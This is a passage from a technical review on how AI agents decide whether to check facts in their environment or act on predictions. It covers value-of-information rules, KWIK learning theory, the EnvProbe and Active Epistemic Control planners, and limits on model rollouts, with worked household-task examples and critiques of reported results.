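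A designer can find λ by replaying recorded tasks with different values of λ and choosing the one at which the average number of queries matches the budget. Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) set an uncertainty threshold this way in *ReDAct*. Their agent passes a decision from a small language model to a larger one when the uncertainty computed from the small model's token probabilities is above the threshold. They recorded 100 ALFWorld episodes with the small model alone, tried every uncertainty value as a threshold, and kept the one that came closest to their target number of calls to the larger model per episode. Passing on about 15% of decisions was enough to match the larger model's success rate. The actual number of calls differed slightly from the target because each call changed the situations the agent met afterwards. Queries to the environment would also change later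 situations, so the designer should measure the query rate again with the gate switched on.

A language model that is told its budget and left to decide how to use it does not seem to spend it well. In *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.4 answered questions that called for an expensive research tool, with a budget of 202, 370 or 644 units. The two larger budgets covered the roughly 322 units needed, yet the model used the tool on only 0.9% of the questions with 370 units and 2.6% with 644. On questions that cheaper tools could answer, a Gemini model used the expensive tool 1.4% of the time with the small and medium budgets, and 19.4% of the time with the large one.

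### Queries that settle several facts, and facts that change nothing

Opening the fridge reveals everything in it, so the agent should add up the losses that one look would avoid. Suppose a recipe needs an egg, butter and milk, each with a probability of 0.9 of being in the fridge, and a mistake about any of them wastes 10 steps. Each guess wastes 1 step on average, less than the 2 steps needed to open the fridge, so an agent whose gate evaluates each fact separately will guess all three times. Together, those guesses waste 3 steps on average, which is more than the 2 steps needed to look.

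The expected losses add up only if each mistake loses its own steps. Suppose instead that the agent loses 10 steps in total, however many of the three items are missing, and that each item has a 0.9 probability of being there. The expected loss is 2.71 steps if the items go missing independently, but 1 step if they always go missing together, as when nobody has done the shopping. The agent should look in the first case and guess in the second. Because the individual probabilities are the same in both cases, the ensemble members also have to predict combinations of facts.

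Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a formula from decision theory that covers these cases:

value of a query = Σ_y P(y) × V(after answer y) − V(now)

Here P(y) is the probability of answer y, and V is the expected result of the best plan given what the agent knows. At each turn the agent makes the query whose value exceeds its cost by the most, and stops when no query's value exceeds its cost.

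The formula gives the right decision for the ten cupboards, whereas treating them as ten separate yes/no facts did not. An agent that plans around one named cupboard after another wastes 45 steps on average. If it first opens one door, it finds the apple one time in ten. Otherwise, nine cupboards remain, with an expected waste of 40 steps. The check therefore reduces the average waste to 36 steps, saving 9 steps and taking 2.

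Checking a fact has no value if the answer cannot change the plan, however uncertain the fact is. If the agent must leave the apple in the fridge overnight anyway, it gains nothing by measuring the temperature first, even with a μ of 0.5. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) uses this principle to test whether agents ask people useful questions. For each hidden fact, a solver calculates how much worse the plan could turn out if that fact remained unknown, and the test includes control facts that leave the plan unchanged. A gate should consider only facts on which some remaining plan depends. It should update the list after every query, since an answer that rules out a plan can make several other facts irrelevant.

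Dong and colleagues tested their rule on guessing animals, diagnosing diseases, choosing flights and online shopping, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned the alternatives, including confidence thresholds, by hand. It has an advantage over a fixed confidence threshold because it accounts for the stakes, such as a correct diagnosis being worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess. The probabilities came from a single model and the answers from a user, so the results support weighing the value of a question against the burden of asking it, but do not test ensemble disagreement.

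The rule looks only one query ahead. If the thermometer is in an unknown drawer, the agent must find it before it can measure the temperature, but the rule gives opening a drawer no value because that alone doesn't change any decision about the apple. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar objection to prices such as λ, which treat the values of separate calls as independent and additive. In simple cases, the designer can avoid the problem by treating the search for the thermometer and the measurement as one query.

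### Learners that must be right or answer "I don't know"

A penalty on queries spreads a budget over the facts but doesn't show how large the budget needs to be. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) studies this question for learners that are not allowed to make mistakes. For each input, the learner must either give an accurate answer or say "I don't know" and then observe the truth. A single inaccurate answer means the whole run fails. The probability of failure must stay below a chosen level, and the number of "I don't know" answers must stay below a fixed bound. The bound must hold for any sequence of inputs, even one chosen to make the learner do badly. This suits an agent, because its own actions determine which inputs it sees next.

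The simplest case has a finite number of candidate models, one of which is true, and observations without noise. The learner starts with all the candidates. If those that remain agree about an input, it gives their answer, which must be right because the true model is among them. If they disagree, it queries the environment and discards every candidate that was wrong. Each query removes at least one candidate and never the true one, so a learner that starts with N candidates needs at most N − 1 queries.

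Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar where one regular starts a fight every evening they attend, unless a second regular is there to prevent it. Ten regulars could fill these two roles in 90 ways, so the learner needs at most 89 queries to predict every evening correctly. If it memorised the result for each possible group of customers, it could need 1,024.

This is the clearest theoretical argument for querying when an ensemble disagrees, but it suits problems where mistakes are intolerable. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes the framework as a special case in which the penalty is infinite for a mistake and finite for abstaining. In the formula, c/L then falls to zero and ε rises to 0.5, so the agent may rely on its own prediction only when it is certain.

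*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010) analyses what a learner gains if it may make a fixed number of mistakes. Allowing mistakes can save many queries. Suppose there are five candidates, one of them true, and the agent may make one mistake about yes/no facts. It can follow the majority until it discovers that a guess was wrong. The true candidate must then have been in the minority, which had at most two members, so one query is enough to identify it. Without the allowed mistake, the agent would need four queries in the worst case.

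An ensemble of language models does not meet the assumptions behind these guarantees. They require one of the candidates to be correct, but five members are a tiny fraction of the possible models and may not include a correct one. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) notes that storing every candidate can take an exponential amount of memory. If all five members make the same mistake, they agree, and the agent guesses wrongly without making a query.

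Discarding members after a single error doesn't work if none is perfect. A member that is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of remaining after 20 queries and less than a 1% chance of remaining after 100. Li and colleagues left open the case where no candidate is true. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) extends the framework to learners that can only approximate the environment, and finds that learning can become substantially slower.

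The ensemble members also return probabilities, and one observation seldom proves a probability wrong. For this case, Li and colleagues give an algorithm that queries whenever two predictors differ by more than a set tolerance and keeps a running total of each one's squared errors. With a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, their bound for two predictors is about 3,300 queries, whereas one query is enough to choose between two candidates when there is no noise. The bound is large because the predictors may differ only slightly. If they always differed by 0.8, the same calculation would give about 50 queries.

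In the noisy version, the learner's answers are probabilities, and they count as accurate if the probabilities are. A learner that correctly gives each of the ten cupboards a probability of 0.1 therefore never has to answer "I don't know" about the apple's location. The theory limits the number of queries needed to learn how the environment works, but the household agent also needs queries to find out what is in it today.

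### When checks use up the task's own steps

A step limit changes how much harm a mistake or a check can do. Suppose the household agent has 12 steps left and needs 9 of them to finish, whether or not the apple is cold. With 3 steps to spare, it has time for a 2-step check, but a mistake that wastes 10 steps would make the task fail. If the designer counts a failed task as a loss of 40 steps, a guess about C now loses 5.36 steps on average, more than the 2 steps a check takes, so the agent should check. With only 1 step to spare, the check would make the task fail, so the agent has to guess. As the limit approaches, the agent should therefore check more readily for a while and then stop checking. Raising λ steadily would not produce the initial increase in checking.

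This calculation requires an estimate of the steps still needed, which language models tend to underestimate. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded five models on four kinds of task, then replayed each run and asked the same model at every turn how much more budget it would need. The models underestimated more often than they overestimated in all 20 combinations of model and task. In runs that eventually failed, they still judged success possible over 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. In a warehouse simulation, extrapolating from the money spent so far often predicted the remaining cost as well as the models did. It is therefore safer to base the number of reserved steps on recorded runs of similar tasks than on the agent's own estimate.

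Liu and colleagues use a world predictor to keep an agent within its budget. Each tool in their tests has a price, and an agent that overspends scores zero. Before each call, the predictor simulates the rest of the task as if every call worked. The program then divides each call's price by its predicted chance of success, because agents tend to repeat a failed call until it works. A call priced at 2 with a 50% chance of success counts as 4. If the total, adjusted for the designer's risk tolerance, exceeds the remaining budget, the program blocks the call and shows the agent the simulated sequence. With this method, agents stayed within budget and solved more tasks than with the alternatives. Agents given only a running report of their spending often exceeded the budget.

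### EnvProbe

EnvProbe, from *Ask the World Before Acting* (Song and Cai, 2026), is the most direct experiment on choosing which facts to check. The agent, which runs on GPT-4o mini, keeps a table of beliefs about an environment that changes during the task. The table records facts such as which software tools are active, where objects are and which routes are open. At each step the agent either acts or checks one fact. A check returns the fact's true value, corrects the table and uses one step. The agent may use at most a quarter of its steps on checks.

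EnvProbe scores each fact by adding four numbers between 0 and 1:

score = criticality + staleness + uncertainty + dependency

- Criticality is the fact's importance to the task, relative to the most important fact.
- Staleness is the agent's estimate of the steps since it last checked the fact, divided by 10 and capped at 1.
- Uncertainty is 1 minus the agent's stated confidence.
- Dependency is 1 if the next action depends directly on the fact, 0.5 if it does so through other facts, and 0 if it doesn't.

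The agent checks the fact with the highest score if that score is at least 1.5. The uncertainty term comes from one model's own statements, so the experiment does not test ensemble disagreement.

Adding the terms is a questionable choice. The expected loss from a guess is the probability that it is wrong times the loss if it is wrong, so it is zero if either is zero. EnvProbe's sum gives a score of 1.7 to a fact with a criticality of 0.1, a staleness of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.6, so the agent may check it even though it is almost irrelevant to the task and the next action does not depend on it.

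Song and Cai prove a bound on what these checks can do to the task:

chance of success ≤ η × (H − Q) / K

Here H is the total number of steps, Q is the average number of checks, K is the number of effective actions the task needs, and η is the highest probability that any one action is effective. Suppose a task has 20 steps, needs 9 effective actions, and each action is effective half the time. Without checks, the bound is above 1, so it doesn't limit the success rate. With five checks, the success rate cannot exceed 83%. More accurate beliefs can make up for the lost steps only by making the remaining actions more effective. To expect ten effective actions from 15 steps rather than 20, the agent must raise η from 0.5 to 0.67.

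They also prove a guarantee for belief accuracy, which holds if a check never adds more later than it would have added earlier. Repeatedly checking the highest-scoring fact then achieves at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best possible improvement, where γ is the ratio of the chosen fact's gain to the largest gain available. The guarantee is 63% if the chosen fact always has the largest gain (γ = 1) and 39% if it always has half the largest gain (γ = 0.5).

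On 220 tasks in which the agent had to activate tools in the right order, 43.1% of its final beliefs were correct with EnvProbe, compared with 31.3% when it checked facts at regular intervals. On 440 tasks about locations and routes, the figures were 34.1% and 30.3%. Song and Cai attribute the smaller gain to changes that happen out of the agent's sight and leave few traces in its record of the task. But on the tool tasks, the agent succeeded most often with regular checks out of the main policies, so more accurate beliefs did not lead to more completed tasks.

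Removing one term at a time from the score shows which ones mattered on the tool tasks:

| Score | Beliefs correct at the end | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All four terms | 43.1% | |
| Without criticality | 27.1% | −15.92 |
| Without dependency | 31.0% | −12.08 |
| Without staleness | 40.5% | −2.59 |
| Without uncertainty | 48.8% | +5.76 |
| Criticality and dependency only | 49.1% | +6.03 |

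The two terms that describe the task account for most of the benefit. Dropping the uncertainty term made the beliefs more accurate but cut task success from 20.5% to 8.2%. Song and Cai attribute the drop to the agent spending too many steps on checks. This is puzzling if the threshold stayed at 1.5, because removing a term can only lower a fact's score. Dropping both staleness and uncertainty gave a task success of 15.9%, and the difference from 20.5% could be due to chance. These results therefore support omitting stated confidence more strongly when the aim is accurate beliefs than when it is finishing tasks.

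Other results are reasons for caution. The paper gives two different values for a policy that chooses checks by uncertainty alone, so neither is a sound basis for comparison. On the location tasks, an agent that never checked appears to have ended with more accurate beliefs than EnvProbe. The log of useful checks shows none for EnvProbe on the tool tasks, even though its accuracy improved most there. Song and Cai attribute this to limitations in the program that scored the checks.

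Their argument against relying on uncertainty alone does not depend on these comparisons. Let E be the number of wrong beliefs and C the number of those that the agent holds with a confidence of at least α. A policy that checks only beliefs with a confidence below α can never reach the C confident errors, so the share of wrong beliefs it can correct is at most

1 − C / E

In the main experiment, the agent held 94% of its wrong beliefs with high confidence, so a policy that never queries high-confidence beliefs could reach at most 6% of the wrong ones at any one step. The same reasoning applies to a gate that queries only when σ is above τ. In that case, C covers the wrong predictions on which the ensemble members agree closely enough to keep σ below τ.

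## Keeping guesses out of committed plans

Some wrong predictions will pass any gate, but an agent can limit the damage by restricting what it uses guesses for. According to *Belief Memory* (2026), existing memory systems for agents store conclusions drawn from partial evidence as if they were certain. If a household agent stores "the apple is cold" this way, it can't tell ten steps later whether it measured the temperature or predicted it.

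Qu designed Active Epistemic Control, the household planner with the two-test gate, to prevent this. A *grounded fact* is one the agent has observed, not just predicted. The agent may use a guess to rule out a plan, but it may use only grounded facts to certify the plan it commits to (carries out).

### Two stores and a verifier

The planner keeps facts and guesses in separate stores. The grounded store holds what the agent has learned from its first observation, its queries and the results of its actions. The planner treats anything the agent hasn't observed as unknown, not false. The belief store holds the guesses, each with its yes/no answer and its σ.

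Qu lets the predictor read only the grounded store, so a prediction cannot use an earlier guess. Suppose the agent guesses that someone has just taken the apple out of the fridge. If the next prediction could use that guess, the ensemble would become confident that the apple is cold, even though the agent had no new evidence.

A language model first writes a few candidate plans and lists each plan's *preconditions*, the facts that must hold for the plan to work. The planner resolves these facts one at a time, by a query or a guess, and removes plans that conflict with the answers. It then passes the highest-scoring plan to a *verifier*, a program that reads only the grounded store. The verifier checks that every precondition is in the store or follows from it by fixed rules, and that applying the plan's actions in order to the grounded facts produces the goal.

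The second check comes from an earlier planner in Qu's (2026) *Teaching LLMs to Ask*. That planner makes no guesses. When a precondition's truth is unknown, the planner first tries to add an action that makes it true, and asks a question only if that fails. It would therefore cool the apple without measuring it first, which is better than measuring first only if the probability that the apple is already cold is below 0.2.

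### The algorithm on the apple task

Suppose the language model proposes three plans for putting a cold apple in the microwave:

| Plan | What the agent does | Precondition |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Puts the apple from the counter in the microwave | The apple is cold |
| Cool | Cools the apple in the fridge first | The fridge is running |
| Swap | Takes another apple from the fridge | There is an apple in the fridge |

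The agent can hear the fridge running, so the grounded store already contains that fact. With an ε of 0.3 and a τ of 0.15, the planner might proceed as follows:

1. It considers whether there is an apple in the fridge. The mean prediction is 0.55, which is too close to call, so the agent spends 2 steps going to the fridge and opening it. It finds no apple, and the planner removes Swap.
2. It considers whether the apple on the counter is cold. The mean prediction is 0.08 and σ is 0.03, so the planner guesses "not cold", records this in the belief store and removes Direct.
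3. No unresolved facts remain. Cool passes both of the verifier's checks, and the agent commits to it.

The guess saves a 2-step measurement. There is an 8% chance that the apple was cold after all, so the guess wastes 0.8 steps on average, but the agent still completes the task.

The outcome is worse if the mean prediction in step 2 is 0.96. The planner guesses "cold", which conflicts with neither Direct nor Cool, so both plans remain. Direct is shorter, so it would probably score higher and go to the verifier. The verifier would reject it because the agent has not measured the apple. The algorithm verifies only the highest-scoring plan, so it would report failure even though Cool would have passed. If the agent starts again with the same grounded facts, the predictor's output will probably be the same, and the planner will fail again.

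This happens because the planner treats a precondition as resolved once it is in either store, but the verifier accepts only grounded facts. The planner therefore never queries a fact it has guessed. It removes any plan that conflicts with the guess, and the verifier rejects any plan that relies on it. A plan that needs the guessed fact can pass only if a later query happens to reveal the fact or the fixed rules imply it.

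The gate therefore saves queries mainly on facts that the final plan doesn't need. For example, the household agent can act on the guess "not cold", because Cool works at any temperature, but not on the guess "cold".

A simple fix would be for the agent to check the guessed preconditions of the best plan just before verification. If a guess was wrong, the planner would restore the plans it had removed. Guesses would then determine which plan the agent checks first. Suppose three plans each need four facts, with none shared between plans, and each check takes 2 steps. Checking all the facts takes 24 steps, but checking only those for the most promising plan takes 8 if its preconditions hold.

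Even with this repair, the rule is too strict for the apple. At a calibrated probability of 0.96, a check is worthwhile only if a mistake would waste more than 50 steps, which is the step limit of an ALFWorld task. Committing only on grounded facts therefore makes sense when a mistake would ruin the task or do irreversible harm, but not when the agent could easily undo the mistake.

### Losing the only workable plan

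Qu argues that guesses affect efficiency but cannot certify a plan as feasible. This is true of the plan the agent commits to, but a wrong guess can still rule out the only plan that would have worked.

The ten cupboards are an extreme case. Suppose each of ten candidate plans needs the apple to be in a different cupboard. The planner guesses "no" for every cupboard and removes all ten plans without opening a door. Letting predictions use earlier guesses would not help, because after nine guesses of "no" the predictor would conclude that the apple must be in the tenth cupboard, which is right only one time in ten. The remedy is again to treat the location as one question with ten possible answers.

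The verifier can also accept a plan it should reject. Its first check, as Qu defines it, tests whether a precondition's value is known, not whether it is the value the plan needs. The planner does compare values after a query, but only for the fact it queried. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether the fridge is running, opens it to look for an apple, and sees that it is switched off. The planner records this but does not remove Cool. "The fridge is running" now has a known value, so Cool passes the first check, and only the second check could still reject it. The planner should compare every new fact with every remaining plan.

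### What the guarantee covers

Qu proves a lower bound on the probability that a committed plan is feasible:

P(feasible) ≥ 1 − Σ_{p ∈ Q} e_p

Here Q is the set of facts that the agent has grounded since the start, and e_p is the highest probability that the recorded value of fact p is wrong. The proof assumes that the verifier reads only grounded facts and that any plan it accepts is feasible if their recorded values are correct. An accepted plan can then be infeasible only if at least one recorded value is wrong. The probability of that is at most the sum of the individual error probabilities, even if the errors are not independent. If the agent has grounded four facts, each with an error rate of at most 1%, an accepted plan is feasible at least 96% of the time.

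The bound does not depend on the predictor's error rate, so the guarantee is the same for a good ensemble and a useless one. However, the bound does not limit how often the agent fails to find a plan.

The error rates must also apply to the cases in which the agent commits, where they can be much higher than a sensor's overall error rate. Suppose that one apple in 20 is cold and that the thermometer is wrong 5% of the time. Among 400 apples, it will read "cold" for 19 of the 20 cold ones and 19 of the 380 warm ones. If the agent commits to Direct whenever the thermometer reads "cold", the plan will fail half the time.

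The proof also assumes that the agent's initial facts are correct and that facts don't change later. But an apple can warm up after its temperature is measured, and opening a fridge makes the fact "the fridge is closed" false. The published update rule adds new facts to the grounded store without deleting old ones, although a separate repair procedure lets new evidence override old facts.

The assumption about the verifier is the most doubtful, because a language model lists the preconditions. If the model omits the requirement that the microwave be empty, the verifier won't check for it. Qu tested the earlier planner on how-to instructions and recipes with some preconditions withheld. Its plans violated resource constraints at a rate of 14.9% on the instructions and 5.8% on the recipes, compared with 26.0% and 15.7% for the best alternative. This suggests that the verifier is useful but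 misses some violations.

### Results on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld

Qu reports an average success rate of 98.7% on the 134 ALFWorld test tasks. The best earlier agent, from *WALL-E 2.0* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), reached 98.3%. That agent compares its predictions with what happens and turns its mistakes into rules written as code.

Both averages match the unweighted mean of the success rates on six types of task, so a type with 17 tasks counts as much as one with 31. *EVOKE* (2026) gives the number of tasks of each type, so we can estimate the failures. WALL-E 2.0 appears to have failed two tasks, one heating task and one that involved moving two objects. Qu's planner appears to have failed one of the 21 cooling tasks. Its 97% on the 23 heating tasks is impossible in a single run, because one failure would give 96%. If the figure represents one failure, each planner failed two tasks.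 One task is 0.75 percentage points of the total, so a difference of 0.4 points is almost no evidence about which planner is better.

Qu's planner solved 88% of tasks at first and about 98% after three or four rounds of learning from its failures. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) reports that ALFWorld's hand-written expert program, which searches the usual places for each object in a fixed order, solves 122 of the 134 tasks, or 91%. A score that high leaves little room to show that a gate helps.

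In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, Qu's planner earned an average reward of 61.36 on tasks like those used in training and 58.62 on unfamiliar ones. The best alternative, from *Agent Planning with World Knowledge Model* (2024), earned 60.12 and 54.75. These rewards include partial credit, so they are not success rates. Qu still describes the experiment as "planned" and leaves the details of the test set for a later version. The larger gain on unfamiliar tasks is promising but hard to interpret without those details.

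Qu also removed parts of the planner and tested it again on ALFWorld:

| Version | Failure rate | Replanning rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Full planner | 2 | 3 |
| Without the gate | 4 | 5 |
| Without the verifier | 9 | 6 |

Qu gives no unit for the failure rates, but the numbers are small whether they are percentages or tasks. The increase from 2 to 4 could easily be due to chance. The increase to 9 is better evidence that verification helps, although it doesn't show which of the two checks matters.

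It is also unclear what the planner did without the gate. If it always guessed, the program used in the experiments must differ from the published algorithm, because the published verifier should have rejected nearly every plan, making the failure rate far higher than 4.

Qu does not report how many queries the planner made, so the results can't show whether the gate saved any. Qu also omits the values of ε and τ and any measurement of calibration. Qu describes a baseline that queries every missing fact before committing, but gives no results for it. If that baseline also solved about 98% of tasks within the step limit, the gate would not be needed for success on this benchmark.

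The results are not clear evidence about ensemble disagreement either, because Qu describes the predictor in two ways. In the main text, it is taken from WALL-E "with ensemble output". In the appendix, it is a language model whose confidence the program converts into σ. Zhou and colleagues built the WALL-E 2.0 predictor to forecast whether an action will succeed, and Qu does not explain how such a predictor estimates whether an apple is cold.

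### Cautious and bold planners

In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied how far an agent should plan beyond what it has seen. Their cautious agents use only observed facts, plan as far as a nearby subgoal, such as an unexplored room, and then extend the plan. Their bold agents fill every gap with an assumption, plan all the way to the goal, and replan when the environment rejects an action. None of these agents uses an uncertainty gate, so the study tests levels of commitment rather than ways of choosing between them.

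In one test, the agents had to find a route through unfamiliar rooms to a coin. Some bold agents also received accurate statistics about the layout, for example that room 2 was directly east of room 1 in 86% of cases. Nearly all the agents that wrote their own plans reached the coin. Averaged over three language models, their costs per problem were:

| Agent | Failed attempts | Calls to the language model |
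|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.04 | 4.37 |
| Bold, without statistics | 2.80 | 3.79 |
| Bold, with statistics | 1.53 | 2.53 |
| Bold at first, then cautious, with statistics | 1.05 | 2.87 |

With statistics, the bold agents made 1.84 fewer calls than the cautious ones but 1.49 more failed attempts. Boldness was therefore worthwhile if a failed attempt was less than about 1.2 times as bad as a call. Without statistics, boldness was worthwhile only if a failed attempt was less than about 0.2 times as bad as a call.

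For a household agent, steps matter more than calls. The closest evidence comes from two simple search programs that did not use a language model. The one that explored only through observed connections took 7.15 steps on average, while the one that planned through arbitrarily assumed connections took 13.60.

Huang and colleagues also built 100 household tasks based on ALFWorld, with realistic room contents that the models could predict from general knowledge. With DeepSeek-Flash, the cautious agents had 1.33 failed attempts per task, compared with 2.83 for the bold ones. With Qwen3.8-27B, the figures were 0.14 and 2.67. The cautious agents made about two more calls per task.

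Other agents in the study wrote a formal description of the problem, which a conventional planning program then solved. When a bold agent using Gemini 3 Flash received the statistics, its failures from contradicting known facts rose from 0.47 to 0.79 per problem on the coin task. It sometimes restored a likely connection that it had already found to be absent. These errors are a reason to store facts and guesses separately, so that a program can prevent a guess from overwriting an observation.

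Observed facts can also cause failures. A cautious agent using DeepSeek-Flash had 1.59 failed attempts per problem on the coin task, and 1.52 of them happened because it had recorded its own location wrongly. Typically, it had copied its starting location and not updated it after moving. A grounded store therefore needs a way to replace facts that are no longer true.

Huang and colleagues recommend that an agent act cautiously when failures have serious consequences or it has no reliable background knowledge, and boldly when it has such knowledge and can recover easily. A gate could make this choice separately for each fact. Huang and colleagues did not test agents that use statistics only to decide where to look, which would be closest to the role Qu intends for guesses. Song and Cai tested an intermediate design, EnvProbe, in which unchecked beliefs stay in the same table as checked ones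 and still influence the agent's actions.

### Keeping probabilities instead of yes/no guesses

Qu's planner loses the apple in the ten cupboards because it rounds each prediction to yes or no. The alternative is to keep the probabilities. In *Belief-State Engine* (2026), Chattopadhayay and Halder describe a program that lists every possible state of the environment and updates the probability of each one after every action and observation:

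b′(s′) ∝ Z(o | s′, a) × Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

Here b(s) is the previous probability of state s, T is the probability that action a turns s into s′, and Z is the probability of observation o if the new state is s′. The program rescales the results so they add up to 1. The language model then chooses the next action using only these probabilities, not the record of past actions and observations. The list of possible places that Kumar and colleagues gave their agents is a simple case of this approach.

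Chattopadhayay and Halder tested the engine with GPT-4o on a standard puzzle in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, opening the other loses 100, and listening loses 1 point but gives the right answer 85% of the time. After one sound, opening the door that seems safe loses 6.5 points on average. After two matching sounds, that door has a 97% chance of being safe, and opening it gains 6.7 points on average.

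With the engine, the agent chose the safe door in 38 of 40 games. An agent that reacted only to the latest sound succeeded in 32, as did one that described its beliefs in words. Both always opened a door after the first sound. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because the agent with the engine succeeded in only 21 of 25 games when the researchers reran the same setup. In a simulated attack on a computer network with 64 possible states, the differences in score between the three agents could have been due to chance. Chattopadhayay and Halder had planned to compare the engine with six alternatives but had the resources for only these two.

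The engine also needs a list of all possible states and correct values for T and Z. A designer can write these down for a puzzle but not for most real kitchens. An ensemble could supply the starting probabilities, but its errors would then affect which plan the agent chooses until observations corrected them.

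## Predictions built on earlier predictions

An agent that compares plans several actions ahead has to predict from its own predictions. For example, it predicts what it will see when it opens the fridge, then uses that to predict what will happen when it reaches inside. Such a chain is called a *rollout*. Qu's planner prevents rollouts by letting the predictor read only grounded facts. For an agent that uses rollouts, a gate set for single predictions is too lenient, because every step can pass even when the chain as a whole is probably wrong.

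### How errors add up

If each step is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, a ten-step rollout has a 40% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The household agent's gate accepts guesses that are wrong up to 20% of the time. At that limit, a chain of ten guesses would contain an error 89% of the time. To keep the whole chain within the 20% limit, each step would have to be wrong no more than 2.2% of the time.

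Errors are seldom independent. If the predictor gets the layout of one kitchen wrong, it may make several mistakes there and none elsewhere. With a 5% error rate per step, the share of ten-step rollouts that contain an error could range from 5%, if all the errors fall in the same rollouts, to 50%, if no rollout has more than one.

One error can also cause others. If the predictor wrongly puts an apple in the fridge, every later prediction about that apple starts from a false premise. If every step after the first error is also wrong, the share of rollouts with an error is still 40%, but on average 2.4 of the ten steps are wrong instead of 0.5.

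In some environments, prediction errors can disappear as the rollout continues. For example, a predictor might put the apple on the wrong shelf of the fridge, but the mistake is gone once the agent has moved the apple to the microwave. If each step has a 50% chance of removing an existing error, 40% of rollouts still contain an error somewhere, but only 9% end in the wrong state. An agent that only needs to know how a plan ends can use the 9% figure, unless an error along the way could cause harm.

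Ensemble uncertainty doesn't automatically reflect errors in earlier predictions. Suppose the members are split over whether there is an apple in the fridge, and the program settles on "yes". At the next step, they all predict that taking the apple leaves the agent holding it. σ is close to zero, although this prediction is wrong whenever the previous one was. σ measures disagreement about what follows from the imagined state, not whether that state is right. If each member instead continued from its own earlier predictions, the split would stay visible with the same number of calls, but the program would have to compare five diverging sequences of predictions.

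### Four ways to limit a rollout

Let σₜ be the ensemble uncertainty at step t. A program can limit a rollout in four ways:

- *Fixed length*: stop after k steps.
- *Single-step threshold*: stop at the first step where σₜ > τ.
- *Accumulated threshold*: stop when σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σₜ exceeds a limit S.
- *Weighting*: keep every step, but multiply its influence by wₜ = 1 / (1 + σₜ).

For an invented six-step rollout:

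| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σₜ | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Running total | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Weight | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

A fixed length of 2 keeps two steps, a τ of 0.15 keeps five, and an S of 0.30 keeps three. Weighting keeps all six, but it gives step 5 more influence than step 4, even though step 5 builds on step 4. Multiplying each step's weight by the weights of all earlier steps would avoid this and leave step 6 with a weight of 0.56. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) describes a related design, in which doubt compounds along the rollout. The weighting formula also discounts very little when the members return probabilities, because σ then cannot exceed 0.5 and no weight falls below 0.67.

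An agent can't query a state it has only imagined. When a rollout stops, the agent has to carry out the actions planned so far, observe the result and start a new rollout from there. If one of those actions is irreversible, the agent should stop and check the environment before taking it.

A sum of σ values has no natural unit, so it's better to turn each σ into an error rate first. Let rₜ be the probability that step t is wrong when all earlier steps were right. If a check takes c steps and would reveal any error so far, and an undetected error wastes L steps, the agent should check when

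1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − rₜ) > c / L

For the household agent, c/L is 20%. With an error rate of 5% per step, the left side is 18.5% after four steps and 22.6% after five, so the agent can predict four steps ahead before it has to check the environment. A gate that compared each step's 5% error rate with 20% separately would never stop the rollout.

### Short rollouts in control tasks

Researchers have tested these rules with true ensembles mainly in simulated control tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop. The predictors are small networks that forecast numbers, such as joint angles and speeds. In most of this work, researchers use the rollouts to help train a *policy*, the program that chooses the robot's actions. The policy learns from both predicted and real steps, so inaccurate rollouts train it to choose the wrong actions.

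Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, introduced MBPO, which uses a fixed length. It repeats four steps:

1. The robot acts in the real environment (here, the simulator) and records what happens.
2. An ensemble of networks learns from these records.
3. The program picks recorded states at random and imagines k steps from each, using a randomly chosen member for every step.
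4. The policy learns from the imagined steps.

Every rollout starts from a state that really occurred, so errors have only k steps to build up, however long the task is. Janner and colleagues derived a bound on how much worse the policy can do in reality than in the model. One part of it grows in proportion to k:

2 × r_max × k × ε / (1 − γ)

Here ε is the model's error per step, r_max is the largest possible reward, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of future rewards. Other parts of the bound shrink as k grows. In the first version of the bound, the best k was zero, which means not using the model at all. The best k was positive only when the bound used the model's error under the current policy and that error was low enough.

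In the hopping task, one-step rollouts kept much of the benefit, and the best schedule lengthened them from 1 to 15 steps during training. Rollouts of 200 steps worked less well, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for the policy to learn effectively. In a task with a four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as a leading model-free method did after 3 million. These results support short rollouts but don't test a gate, because the ensemble's disagreement did not affect when a rollout stopped.

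### Stopping when the members disagree

*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) keeps MBPO's short rollouts but adapts their length to where the model seems reliable. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stops a rollout when the largest difference between any two members' predictions at a single step exceeds a threshold. In a test with a simulated robot arm, planning with the model without this rule gave worse results than the original MBPO policy. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) removes the cap on length and stops only when uncertainty exceeds a threshold taken from the range of uncertainty in the training data.

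*On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) presents Infoprop, which estimates at each step how many bits of uncertainty about the real next state remain because the ensemble members disagree. The estimate is zero if they agree perfectly. Infoprop stops the rollout if the estimate for a single step exceeds one threshold or the running total exceeds another.

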